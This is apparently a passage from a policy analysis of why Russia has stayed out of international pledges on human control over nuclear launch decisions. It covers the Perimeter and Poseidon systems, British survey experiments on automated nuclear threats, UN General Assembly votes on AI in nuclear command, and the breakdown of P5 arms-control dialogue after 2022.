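Suppose that, in a crisis, the Russian president fears an attack and turns Perimeter on. Warheads then destroy Moscow and kill the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Sensors register the explosions, communication with the General Staff is cut off, and authority passes to a captain in the bunker. He fires the command missiles, and the surviving missiles launch from their silos.

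This launch would comply with the sentence Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the captain made that decision and could have refused. It would also meet the narrow formula in Paul Dean's invitation of May 2024. Neither text covers how a person comes to hold the decision, so neither rules out a machine choosing the moment and the person. The fully automatic version that Soviet planners rejected would not comply on any ordinary reading.

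The P3 wording is much harder to satisfy because it requires human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing the decision. The captain's only information comes from sensors and a dead line, which nobody has checked, and he cannot call anyone to find out whether Moscow has survived. He would not control the assessment of the situation, though a defender could argue that listening to a silent line involves him in it. Human control of the execution is also doubtful, since the silo crews have no part in it. Russia would have a better defence on that point, because the captain started the process himself and every ballistic missile flies without human help once launched.

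Russia's own assurance of March 2026 fits Perimeter only in part. "Decisive human involvement and judgment" describes the captain's role fairly well, but the highest leadership would not have "strict control", because the leaders would be dead. Russia could say that they exercised control earlier, when they turned the system on and set the conditions. Similarly, the doctrine's rule that the president takes the decision holds only if turning the system on counts as deciding.

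So Perimeter would have given Russia a reason to avoid the P3 text but little reason to avoid the Lima one. Russia's own text is in one respect harder to reconcile with Perimeter than the Lima sentence, which does not require the human in control to be a leader. If the ministry aimed to protect the system from scrutiny, it chose its words carelessly, though Russia can interpret its own text without justifying the interpretation to a co-signatory.

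### Whether doubt about automation helps Russia

A pledge that Perimeter complies with could still be unwelcome if Russia gains from doubts about who, or what, would launch its missiles. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicidal. In theory, a leader can make the threat more believable by giving up some freedom to back down, as a driver in a game of chicken might by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A computer programmed to launch under certain conditions would do so regardless of the consequences, so Schwartz and Horowitz expected threats to work better with a computer in charge.

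Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants read that he would make the final decision to launch. Others read that Russian AI systems would launch automatically once early-warning systems detected the NATO action. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also read that intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on.

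Participants estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also rated their support for crossing it on a seven-point scale and estimated the risk of a mistaken launch. The 800 citizens in the first sample and about 1,060 in the second each read one of the two threats. The 117 members of parliament read both, in random order, because the sample was too small to divide. For the second sample and the MPs, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the "final decision", since someone might be able to override a real system.

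| Sample | Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for crossing Putin's line | Perceived risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
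| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without: no significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without: no significant difference |

The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to cross the line but did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so chose to avoid the worst case. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them an easier excuse to offer voters for backing down. The difference was only 0.18 of a point on the seven-point scale. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) for a wider audience, describes the effects they found as "meaningful but modest".

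The experiments are limited as evidence of why Russia stayed out of the pledges. The participants were British, so the results show how people in a target country might react, not what Russian leaders believe. The imaginary system launches in response to conventional missiles or aircraft and supports an invasion, whereas Perimeter acts after nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive. Britons who fear the imaginary system have no particular reason to fear Perimeter unless their own side plans to strike first.

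The experiments also did not test uncertainty about whether a state has automated its launches. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state might benefit from keeping others guessing, as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan, because even a modest probability of automation could frighten an opponent while sparing the state some of the drawbacks of announcing it. That is plausible, but they told their participants that the system was on, and they accept that doubt could weaken the effect. One result may bear on vague threats in general. When Putin's warning did not mention nuclear weapons, the MPs put the chance of their use at 34.3 per cent. An explicit nuclear threat, with the weapons under his own control, raised that estimate to 38.5 per cent, and adding automation raised it by less than one further percentage point.

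At least one senior Russian figure has used Perimeter's reputation as a threat. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council and former president, was trading insults online with Donald Trump, who had called Russia's economy dead. Medvedev wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "Dead Hand", as Perimeter is also known, could be, though he said it does not exist in nature. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's statements.

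Medvedev's post supports the claim that some people in Moscow like to keep the idea of Dead Hand alive. It is poor evidence about the pledges, because he did not mention them and often makes such threats without announcing policy. Trump did not become more cautious after the post.

In an interview in December 2024, a month after the Lima meeting, Karakaev called it "currently impractical" to let a machine replace a person in deciding on nuclear use, according to Su and colleagues. He said that AI had not been fully studied even for routine operations in his forces, and that weapons of such power need constant human attention. The word "currently" leaves room for change, but a government that wanted others to fear an automated launch would not normally have its rocket commander rule one out. Karakaev also confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, so he seems to see no conflict between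 Perimeter and human decisions. His remark is earlier and more direct than the statement about AI and launch decisions in Russia's national report, although it was not a commitment to other states.

### Poseidon

A human-control pledge might also affect Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone with nuclear propulsion and a nuclear warhead. Putin unveiled it in March 2018 and announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. Su and colleagues describe it as an autonomous vehicle and say its development raises "clear concerns". They also report that no autonomous nuclear system is thought to be in operation yet.

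Poseidon raises a different question from Perimeter because it is a weapon, not a system for ordering weapons into use. If a president orders a Poseidon to attack a port, a human has decided to use it, and the Lima sentence is satisfied. But the drone might then travel for a long time, steering itself through water that blocks most radio signals. The P3 promise human control over the execution of the decision, and whether Poseidon meets that standard depends on what its software can do on the way. If it only follows a route to a fixed target, it resembles a slow cruise missile. If it can choose a new target, or wait offshore and attack when it loses contact with Russia, the launch order leaves important decisions to a machine. Russia has not published enough detail to show which of these it can do.

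Like Perimeter, Poseidon therefore gives Russia a reason to dislike the wide wording but very little reason to refuse the narrow one. Su and colleagues make the proposal that would hurt Russia most, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think such a ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear arms, since states could otherwise avoid it by calling a system conventional. None of the existing pledges goes that far.

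### Officers in the chain

The main objection to the Perimeter explanation is that people decide whether to launch, so Russia could make the pledge and keep the system. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Like the captain in the bunker, those commanders may have to act when the leaders are dead and no one can be reached to confirm the order. Planning for such a launch did not keep Britain from joining the wide P3 pledge in 2022, although the comparison is imperfect because Britain does not use a computer to decide when the letters apply.

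However, a person in the chain may have little real control. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported several American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged that it was malfunctioning. According to War on the Rocks, the number of missiles was suspiciously small for a real attack, and the early-warning radars had not detected them. An officer who enters a bunker in a crisis, loses contact with Moscow and sees that the sensors have registered explosions has much less information for judging whether an attack is real. Schwartz and Horowitz also fear that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion without examining it, may lead the next person in Petrov's position to simply believe the machine.

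A machine can cause this kind of trouble without being connected to the missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to the earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. RAND's three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war are a false early warning, a false indication of attack from Dead Hand, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia's borders.

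The disagreement is about how free the officers in the bunker are to refuse to launch, which depends on things outsiders do not know, such as their orders, their training and whether they can see the raw sensor readings. Officers ordered to launch whenever the conditions are met would add little beyond a delay, but officers expected to use their judgment may be the best safeguard in the system, since a single person who doubts the data can stop the launch.

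But even if the officers' freedom is mostly nominal, it does not follow that Perimeter kept Russia out of the pledges. Nominal freedom would mean that a narrow pledge requires very little, which makes it easier for a state with such a system to sign. A state that wanted to conceal how little judgment its officers exercise could use the Lima sentence to do so.

A weaker version of the explanation remains possible. Joining a pledge invites questions, and Russian officials may not have wanted to discuss Perimeter with American diplomats or have the Foreign Ministry ask the General Staff how it works. The military's habits of secrecy would be enough to produce that reluctance, whether or not Perimeter breaks any pledge. This is difficult to test because such reluctance would leave little public evidence. The national report counts against it to some extent, since anyone who reads its claim of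 "decisive human involvement" can ask how that applies to Perimeter. The ministry made the claim in March 2026 without any other state as a partner, so worry about Perimeter cannot be the whole reason Russia had not joined a pledge before.

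## Objection to Western-led initiatives as an explanation

Russia's assurance in March 2026 that people control its nuclear weapons suggests another reason for its absence from the joint pledges. Moscow may object less to the idea than to the governments that wrote the pledges and the settings in which they wrote them. This explanation fits the P3 paper of 2022 most easily, because the paper opened by condemning Russia's war and the other parties to the treaty received it as a finished text.

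This explanation could mean that Russia objects to Western authorship, or that it objects to any text it did not help to write. In the first case, Russia should be able to support a similar text from Mexico, while in the second it would treat that text no better than one from the United States. Votes at the United Nations in 2025 make it possible to distinguish the two, at least roughly.

### Moscow's case on law and forum

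According to Kommersant, Russian officials have repeatedly indicated that states will need international agreements restricting the military use of AI, but they think it is too early to discuss them. They argue that states should first analyse how existing international law applies to weapons that use AI. On this reasoning, new rules make sense only once that analysis has revealed a gap.

Vadim Kozyulin of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, already holds particular people responsible for war crimes, including any they commit with AI. That is a reason to expect few gaps in the law. He also said that Russia sees states as the main regulators of the technology, which is consistent with the Foreign Ministry's position at the UN in April 2026 that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

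Moscow prefers to discuss weapons with AI in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The parties to that convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A government could favor this procedure because it wants rules everyone will obey or because it wants no rules.

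The legal argument is a serious objection to rushing into a treaty, but a much weaker one to a human-control pledge, which creates no law and so cannot conflict with the results of a legal review. Humanitarian law also deals largely with who is responsible for an unlawful attack, while a pledge is meant to prevent a machine from mistakenly starting a nuclear war, after which there might be no court to assign blame. The expert group in Geneva works on conventional weapons and is not an obvious place to discuss how a president receives warning of a missile attack, so Russia's preference for it does little to explain why Russia stayed out of the nuclear pledges.

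### The REAIM summits

The REAIM summits on military AI seem at first to support the explanation. The Netherlands, a NATO member, and South Korea, an American ally, started them outside the UN and decided whom to invite. The "Blueprint for Action", the non-binding declaration from the 2024 Seoul summit, repeats the wide P3 formula in its passage on nuclear weapons.

Russia was absent from Seoul because the organisers had not invited it, so it had no chance to refuse the Blueprint there. Su and colleagues name REAIM as a place where nuclear-armed states and others could exchange views and align their principles, but Russia cannot do so there unless the hosts invite it.

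Russia's exclusion from the summits could still have made it hostile to their outcomes. The closest thing to a Russian comment on such documents came in October 2025, when a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that declarations on human control over nuclear weapons would be speculative until states had agreed on the terms. The diplomat did not mention REAIM.

The founders of REAIM also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where Russia has a vote. In 2025 the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva, including on "existing and emerging normative proposals". The vote was 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Russia voted against, together with the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, abstained, as did Iran and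 Nicaragua.

The UN exchange on military AI took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. Russia could not claim to have been excluded from a meeting of UN member states, yet it had voted against holding it. Its view that new rules are premature would explain that vote, but resentment at the guest list in Seoul would not.

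### What the Assembly asked for in Resolution 80/23

Mexico began consulting other governments about a text on AI in nuclear command in July 2025 and presented it to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, on 30 October. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-authored the draft, and Brazil and Bolivia were among the later sponsors, according to the UN's library record for *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). None of these countries has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO, and Kazakhstan is a treaty ally of Russia.

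The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted in December, has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice. Those policies should also state that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would work out in existing disarmament bodies. The fourth places the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

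The resolution uses the strong verb "demands", but General Assembly resolutions like this one are not binding. Mexico told the committee that the draft set up no new process and cost nothing. The resolution is still broader than the Lima statement, which concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the P3 paper, which concerns the actions critical to that decision. It covers whole systems, including their communications links.

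The preamble could be read as having a Western slant. In it, the Assembly takes note of the affirmation by China and the United States in Lima, urges "other similar explicit declarations", and takes note of the long-standing policy of France and Britain. Russia is the only P5 state not named as having made a pledge, so the request to nuclear-weapon states that had "not yet done so" applied most obviously to Russia. Russia could have complained that Mexico was singling it out, or that the draft turned other countries' wording into a standard, but it did not.

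### Russia's explanation of its vote

All nine nuclear-armed states spoke on 30 October, the day before the committee voted, but only Russia discussed Mexico's draft. The UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) is an automatic transcript of the English interpretation, so its exact wording is unreliable, but Russia's argument is clear enough.

Russia's representative called it "counterproductive" to isolate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability. Su and colleagues define strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. The representative said that, because the subject is extremely sensitive, mainly states with nuclear weapons should discuss it. The representative also called the draft "clearly premature" because it prejudged the result of wider talks on military AI, in which governments had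 not yet agreed what AI is or what human control means. Without agreed language, the representative argued, any commitment would be open to many interpretations. Russia said it would vote against the draft and urged other delegations to do the same.

The complaint about definitions has some merit. Su and colleagues report that each country has its own understanding of human control. One government may mean that a person must approve each action, and another that a person supervises a machine and can step in. States also disagree about what a nuclear command system includes. In Chinese usage the term refers mainly to software and applications, while in American usage it covers a much larger set of infrastructure. Switzerland's representative raised a related doubt in the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), saying that the text did not take account of what is specific to human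 control in the nuclear field.

But Switzerland voted for the draft and asked for improvements. The draft's third paragraph, which calls for common understandings, was an attempt to supply what Russia said was missing. Russia might answer that the Assembly was the wrong place to work out such understandings, since most of its members have no nuclear weapons. That answer is coherent, but it fits awkwardly with Russia's record. In May 2024 the State Department had suggested human-control statements in a P5 setting, where only nuclear-weapon states would have been present. And four months after telling the committee that commitments without agreed definitions were speculative, Russia published its own commitment, which does not define "decisive human involvement" either.

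Russia's representative also did not tell the committee whether humans control Russian nuclear weapons. The representative could have separated the principle of human control from the objections to Mexico's text in one sentence, as the three Western nuclear powers did in their explanation the next day.

### Opposition from Washington, London and Paris

The committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association dates the vote to 6 November, which is probably when the committee voted on the companion resolution about military AI in general. The 31 October date is correct for the nuclear text, because France delivered a joint American, British and French statement after that vote, and the statement is dated 31 October.

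In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments gave only one reason for opposing the draft, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also repeated their commitment to human control in the broad wording of 2022. The Assembly's text mentioned benefits only for disarmament, disarmament verification and reducing nuclear risk. It left out the analysis of warning data, for which American nuclear forces already use machine learning. The three governments may have wanted a text that accepted such uses, although their statement does not address this.

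Other governments had the same worry but did not vote against the draft. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia also wanted the draft to say more about opportunities, but voted in favour because it saw the draft as a useful signal that other countries expect human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The American delegation gave a more political reason for opposing the companion resolution, which covered military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association, the delegation said the text risked leading towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, so its position had changed with the administration. Neither Britain nor France voted against the companion resolution or abstained on it.

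Nine states opposed the nuclear text in the final vote on 1 December. They were the six nuclear-armed opponents in the table, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2026).

| State | Vote on 1 December 2025 | Did the Assembly note a pledge by this state? | What it told the committee about the draft |
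|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Yes, with China | Too little on the benefits of AI; restated its pledge |
| United Kingdom | Against | Yes, with France | The same, in a joint statement |
| France | Against | Yes, with the United Kingdom | The same, in a joint statement |
| Russia | Against | No | Premature, undefined terms, a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states |
| China | Abstained | Yes, with the United States | Spoke only on another draft on 30 October |
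| India | Abstained | No | Spoke on other drafts on 30 October |
| Pakistan | Abstained | No | Spoke on other drafts on 30 October |
| Israel | Against | No | Spoke on other drafts on 30 October |
| North Korea | Against | No | Spoke on other drafts on 30 October |

### A text that was not Western

These votes are hard to reconcile with the idea that Russia objects to Western initiatives in particular. Mexico wrote the draft, countries from Latin America, Central Asia and the Pacific sponsored it, and the United States, Britain and France opposed it. If Russia's main concern had been to resist Western leadership, it could have supported the non-nuclear majority against the West, or at least abstained with China, but it voted with the West.

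None of Russia's stated reasons concerns the drafters' nationality. Taking those reasons at face value is simpler than saving the explanation by arguing that Mexico's draft was Western in substance because its preamble relied on the Lima and P3 pledges. Russia never made that argument, and the governments that had made the P3 pledge did not want the resolution.

Russia behaved in much the same way over another draft in the same committee. Brazil and Norway proposed a group of scientific and technical experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament. Russia objected that such work made no sense apart from negotiations on a specific treaty. It said that it would not take part, that it would not recognise the authority of anything the group produced without Russian experts, and that it would renegotiate the verification rules "from scratch" in future talks. According to the UN voting record, 167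 states voted in favour, including Britain and France. Only Russia and the United States voted against, and Iran and Israel abstained.

That statement is good evidence for the broader explanation that Russia objects to texts and bodies it does not shape. It suggests that Russia would give no weight to material prepared without Russians, whoever prepared it. Brazil's part in the proposal did not change Russia's position, and neither did Mexico's authorship of the resolution on AI.

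### Texts Russia writes and the forum it prefers

If Russia objects to Western authorship, it should be more cooperative when it writes the text. It joined the Western powers in the P5 leaders' statement of January 2022 on preventing nuclear war, which was a Russian initiative according to Ambassador Belousov. However, the statement came about seven weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it also fits the explanation that the collapse of relations made Russia less cooperative.

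In November 2026 Russia put its own resolution on AI before the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. CNews (2026) reports in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-wrote it and that the committee adopted it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. Its 13 points include wider access to AI for developing countries, respect for human rights and a warning against letting a few companies and states monopolise the technology. Western states opposed it, mainly because of its provisions on sharing technology.

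Russia is therefore open to UN resolutions on AI, and any doubts about how to define AI did not stop it from writing one. But its text explicitly excluded military uses, which is consistent with its view that talks on military AI belong elsewhere. Russia was free to draft what it wanted and chose not to propose any principle on human control over weapons. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, accused the Western opponents of trying to postpone important decisions. Egypt had expressed much the same frustration with the nuclear powers a year earlier, after the vote on Mexico's draft. It regretted that they had "elected to turn their back" on the draft even though Mexico had made it much less ambitious to win them over.

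Russia has opposed a binding treaty in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the setting it recommends. At the session of 31 August to 4 September 2026, Russia and the United States had provisions on human control removed from the text. They also effectively blocked a legally binding agreement, according to a Washington Post report cited by Lenta.ru. When the convention's 128 parties met for a week in November, Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, which Russia, the United States and Israel opposed. On 21 November the parties agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

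Russia did accept that compromise, which it could have blocked. Otherwise, its conduct in Geneva is not what one would expect if it objected only to the choice of forum. It took part in a body that works by consensus, and it worked to weaken a text about human control. The subject was conventional weapons, so Russia might still be stricter about nuclear ones. A year earlier, it had also voted against a General Assembly resolution, passed by 164 votes to 6, that called on the parties to finish the expert group's work with a view to future negotiations.

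### Whether all nuclear-armed states resist outside limits

Many analysts would say that the vote on Resolution 80/23 has little to do with Russia in particular. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. Governments with nuclear weapons guard their command systems closely and do not want 118 other governments telling them how to run those systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an analysis from the Observer Research Foundation in India, describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states in their reactions to the resolution. On this reading, when Russia demands that nuclear-armed states lead the discussion, it is saying unusually frankly what the others also think.

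This reply is persuasive about the vote, though it overlooks some differences between the states. China, India and Pakistan abstained, which could reflect doubt about the wording as easily as resistance to the principle. The three Western powers objected to the draft's tone, while Russia objected to having a draft at all. Still, the United States voted the same way as Russia, though for a different stated reason, and a common interest in keeping outsiders away from nuclear command explains this better than hostility to the West does.

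Objection to Western-led initiatives does not explain why Russia, unlike the rest of the P5, has not agreed a pledge with another nuclear-armed state. Nuclear-armed states typically resist texts written by others, but that reluctance did not stop Britain, France and the United States from promising human control in a joint paper, or China from agreeing a sentence on it with the United States.

A new Assembly vote on nuclear command would test this explanation better than the last one did. Russia would be voting after publishing its own assurance, which partly meets the Assembly's request for a national policy, although it does not mention AI or explicitly rule out autonomous launch decisions. If Russia moved to an abstention, the gap in the 2025 record between its practice and its votes would seem to reflect timing and reluctance to back a text it had not written. Another vote against would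 suggest that it wants no collective text on the subject, even one it already largely satisfies.

Dislike of other governments' drafts also cannot explain why Russia took nearly two years after the State Department's appeal of May 2024 to publish a statement it could word as it liked. Nor does it explain why Russia, which says it proposed the January 2022 statement on nuclear war to the other four, has not publicly proposed one on human control.

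## Linkage to wider arms control and the loss of dialogue after 2022

Russia may have stayed out of the joint pledges because of what diplomats call linkage, in which a state refuses to settle one arms-control question until the other side settles others with it or their whole relationship improves. Russia's larger disputes with the West include NATO's expansion, American missile defence and the war in Ukraine. It is also possible that Russia would have accepted a joint pledge on human control, but that after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 its officials no longer met the people they would have had to write it with.

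Russia may have chosen to stay out of the pledges because it linked them to wider arms control, or it may have lacked the opportunity to join because dialogue broke down after 2022. These explanations are hard to tell apart because both draw on the same few years of diplomacy, and because a government that practises linkage also closes diplomatic channels.

### From the January 2022 statement to the end of New START

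P5 officials at deputy-minister level began consulting on nuclear policy in about 2010. Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state who now chairs the Arms Control Association's board, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* that the governments intended to keep these meetings separate from their other disputes. Officials at that level last met in December 2021. That meeting led to the joint statement of 3 January 2022, in which the five leaders affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said they would maintain and strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, which is about the closest the five have come to a joint text on human control.

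In December 2021 Russia published draft treaties that would have stopped NATO from admitting new members, and American and Russian diplomats discussed them in Geneva on 10 January 2022. The two countries already had a forum for nuclear matters, the strategic stability dialogue that Biden and Putin had started in June 2021. The United States suspended that dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

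New START took longer to fail. Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear bases in August 2022, and in November it called off a meeting of the commission that handled treaty disputes. Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, though the Foreign Ministry said Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The ministry has since said that persistent American violations and hostile actions justified the suspension, according to The Conclave's *Russia declares end of nuclear weapons reduction deal with US* (2026).

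In June 2023 Jake Sullivan tried to get around these disputes by offering talks on nuclear risks that could go ahead despite the disagreement over Ukraine. Dmitri Peskov's first reaction was friendly, but Russia turned the offer down at the end of the year. On 18 January 2024 Sergey Lavrov said publicly that he saw no basis for such talks while the United States was working against Russia in Ukraine, though he did not rule them out for the future.

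On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries observe New START's central limits for one more year after the treaty expired. The United States did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Nikolai Sokov reported for the European Leadership Network that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. No negotiations on a successor had begun. Washington wanted China included in any talks, and Russian officials wanted Britain and France included because they regard the three Western powers as, in the words of Chatham House's *The US and Russia*, "a de facto nuclear alliance in NATO".

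### Linkage in officials' own words

Russian officials openly tie nuclear dialogue to wider political relations. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, told a club of diplomats and experts in Moscow on 16 April 2026 that Russia was open to dialogue among the nuclear powers, but that such engagement "cannot be separated from the overall state of relations between the parties" (Ryabkov, 2026, *Is There a Future for Arms Control*). He wanted the other side to refrain from encroaching on Russia's "core interests" and to help remove the contradictions that could lead to war. He mentioned NATO's expansion, the planned American missile shield known as the Golden Dome, and the growing British and French arsenals.

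Three weeks later Andrey Belousov went further at the review conference in New York. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Belousov (2026) told the committee on disarmament that the nuclear powers must first eliminate the "root causes" of their conflicts, or "none of the models for reducing nuclear danger can be viable". Ryabkov had been talking mainly about arms control, which usually means negotiated limits on weapons. Belousov's condition applies to any attempt to make nuclear war less likely, which would include human control, since the P3 had presented it as one of nine such steps.

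The Russian Foreign Ministry has published an even longer list of grievances, including high-precision conventional weapons, American nuclear weapons in Europe, possible weapons in space, imbalances in conventional forces and Western sanctions. A state with so many complaints can nearly always point to one that is unresolved, and many non-nuclear states object to linkage for this reason. Strategic Simplicity notes that the New Agenda Coalition rejected the idea that disarmament must wait until "undefined security circumstances improve".

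Russia's national report of March 2026 applies the same reasoning to measures for reducing nuclear risk. Strategic Simplicity interprets the report to mean that Russia ties such measures to the international security environment, considers them futile at present, and will not pursue them through the group of five. But the report also lists measures that Russia will continue, including notifications, communication lines and the practice of not aiming missiles at other nuclear powers. Russia is therefore resisting new arrangements but does not make the existing ones depend on better relations.

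Russia had taken this position before 2026. In August 2022, days after the P3 issued their paper, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) stated that ideas for reducing nuclear risk belonged in "the general context" of reducing confrontation. It pointed instead to a working paper that all five had agreed in December 2021, and said that Russia remained committed to it. The ministry did not mention the P3 paper in that passage, but the passage is the closest thing to a Russian reply from that time. In July 2024, less than three months after Paul Dean's invitation, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) called "compartmentalized" work on transparency and the verification of disarmament inadequate. It argued that such work touched on sensitive matters of national security and should not go ahead without regard to the strategic situation.

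Neither statement concerned AI. Russia applied the idea to AI in its October 2025 speech against Mexico's draft resolution, objecting to separating the nuclear uses of AI from strategic stability. This is the strongest evidence in Russian officials' public statements that linkage was a reason for rejecting a text on human control, though Russia gave other reasons in the same speech.

Linkage also gives Russia a reason to dislike even a pledge that requires no concessions. Belousov complained that the three Western powers were "moving away" from the January 2022 statement by creating a risk of direct war between nuclear states. The Collective Security Treaty Organization (2026), Russia's alliance with several other former Soviet states, called on all five signatories to adhere strictly to that statement. If Russian officials believe that three of them have broken the last declaration, they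 have little reason to sign another with the same governments. They might also expect Western leaders to keep arming Ukraine while presenting a joint photograph or sentence as proof that relations with Moscow were returning to normal.

### Exceptions to linkage

Russia has not consistently refused to join declarations while wider disputes are unsettled. In January 2022 it already had most of its current complaints about NATO and missile defence, yet by Belousov's account it initiated that month's joint statement. The linkage explanation therefore depends on the war having made Russia less willing to sign things than it had been when it was merely demanding a new security order in Europe. That is believable, but the complaints about NATO and missile defence would then explain little of Russia's reluctance.

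Putin's offer on New START is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. He asked Washington to reciprocate and not to upset the existing balance, but he did not require it to settle the war or NATO's future first. Russia was proposing a small, separate step during a wider dispute, the kind of step it had refused when Sullivan suggested one.

Critics doubt the offer was serious. Anna Davis (2026), in *Russia Concerned About Upcoming NPT Review*, argues that Putin often signals commitment to strategic stability without following through, and that the Kremlin then blamed the United States for the treaty's end. Strategic Simplicity calls the offer empty because Russia had long refused to carry out the treaty's verification measures or discuss a successor. Chatham House also questions whether the offer was sincere, but considers it a chance to preserve some mutual restraint. If the critics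 are right, Russia gave up nothing, and the offer was no real exception to linkage. But a human-control pledge would also have required Russia to give up almost nothing, so it could have offered one in the same spirit.

Russia's assurance of March 2026 is the hardest fact to explain as linkage, which means withholding something the other side wants until it makes concessions. Washington had asked Russia for a statement, and Russia published one saying that people have the decisive role in its nuclear decisions. It asked for nothing in return and attached no condition about Ukraine, NATO or missile defence, although in the same report it made new risk-reduction measures depend on the security environment.

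The two positions are consistent if Russia applies linkage only to its dealings with other governments. On this reading, a joint text is a form of cooperation that has to wait for better relations, but Russia can describe its own practice at any time because doing so commits it to nothing with another government.

Linkage would then explain why Russia gave its assurance alone, but not why it did so in 2026. Russia was just as free to describe its own practice in 2022 or 2024.

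### What the five governments discussed

The timing of the joint pledges supports the view that the loss of dialogue helps explain Russia's absence from them. All of them date from after February 2022, when, according to Countryman, senior contacts among the five "all but stopped". He does not blame Moscow alone, because leaders in London, Paris and Washington also resisted high-level meetings on the principle that there should be no business as usual during the war. Pranay Vaddi recalled that the Lima sentence took a couple of years to obtain from China, although Washington and Beijing were on speaking terms throughout. American officials had no comparable series of meetings in which to seek the same sentence from Russia. The January 2022 statement came out of a meeting of deputy ministers, and the five had not met at that level again by March 2025, when Countryman's article appeared.

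Lower-ranking officials continued to meet. Countryman writes that they were two bureaucratic levels below the previous participants and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. Some of them told him that their discussions were often more substantive than those among their superiors had been. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) has collected the official announcements, including a Russian press release on a working-level meeting in Geneva in July 2024 and a Chinese one on a meeting in Dubai on 4 December 2024, where the five had a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines".

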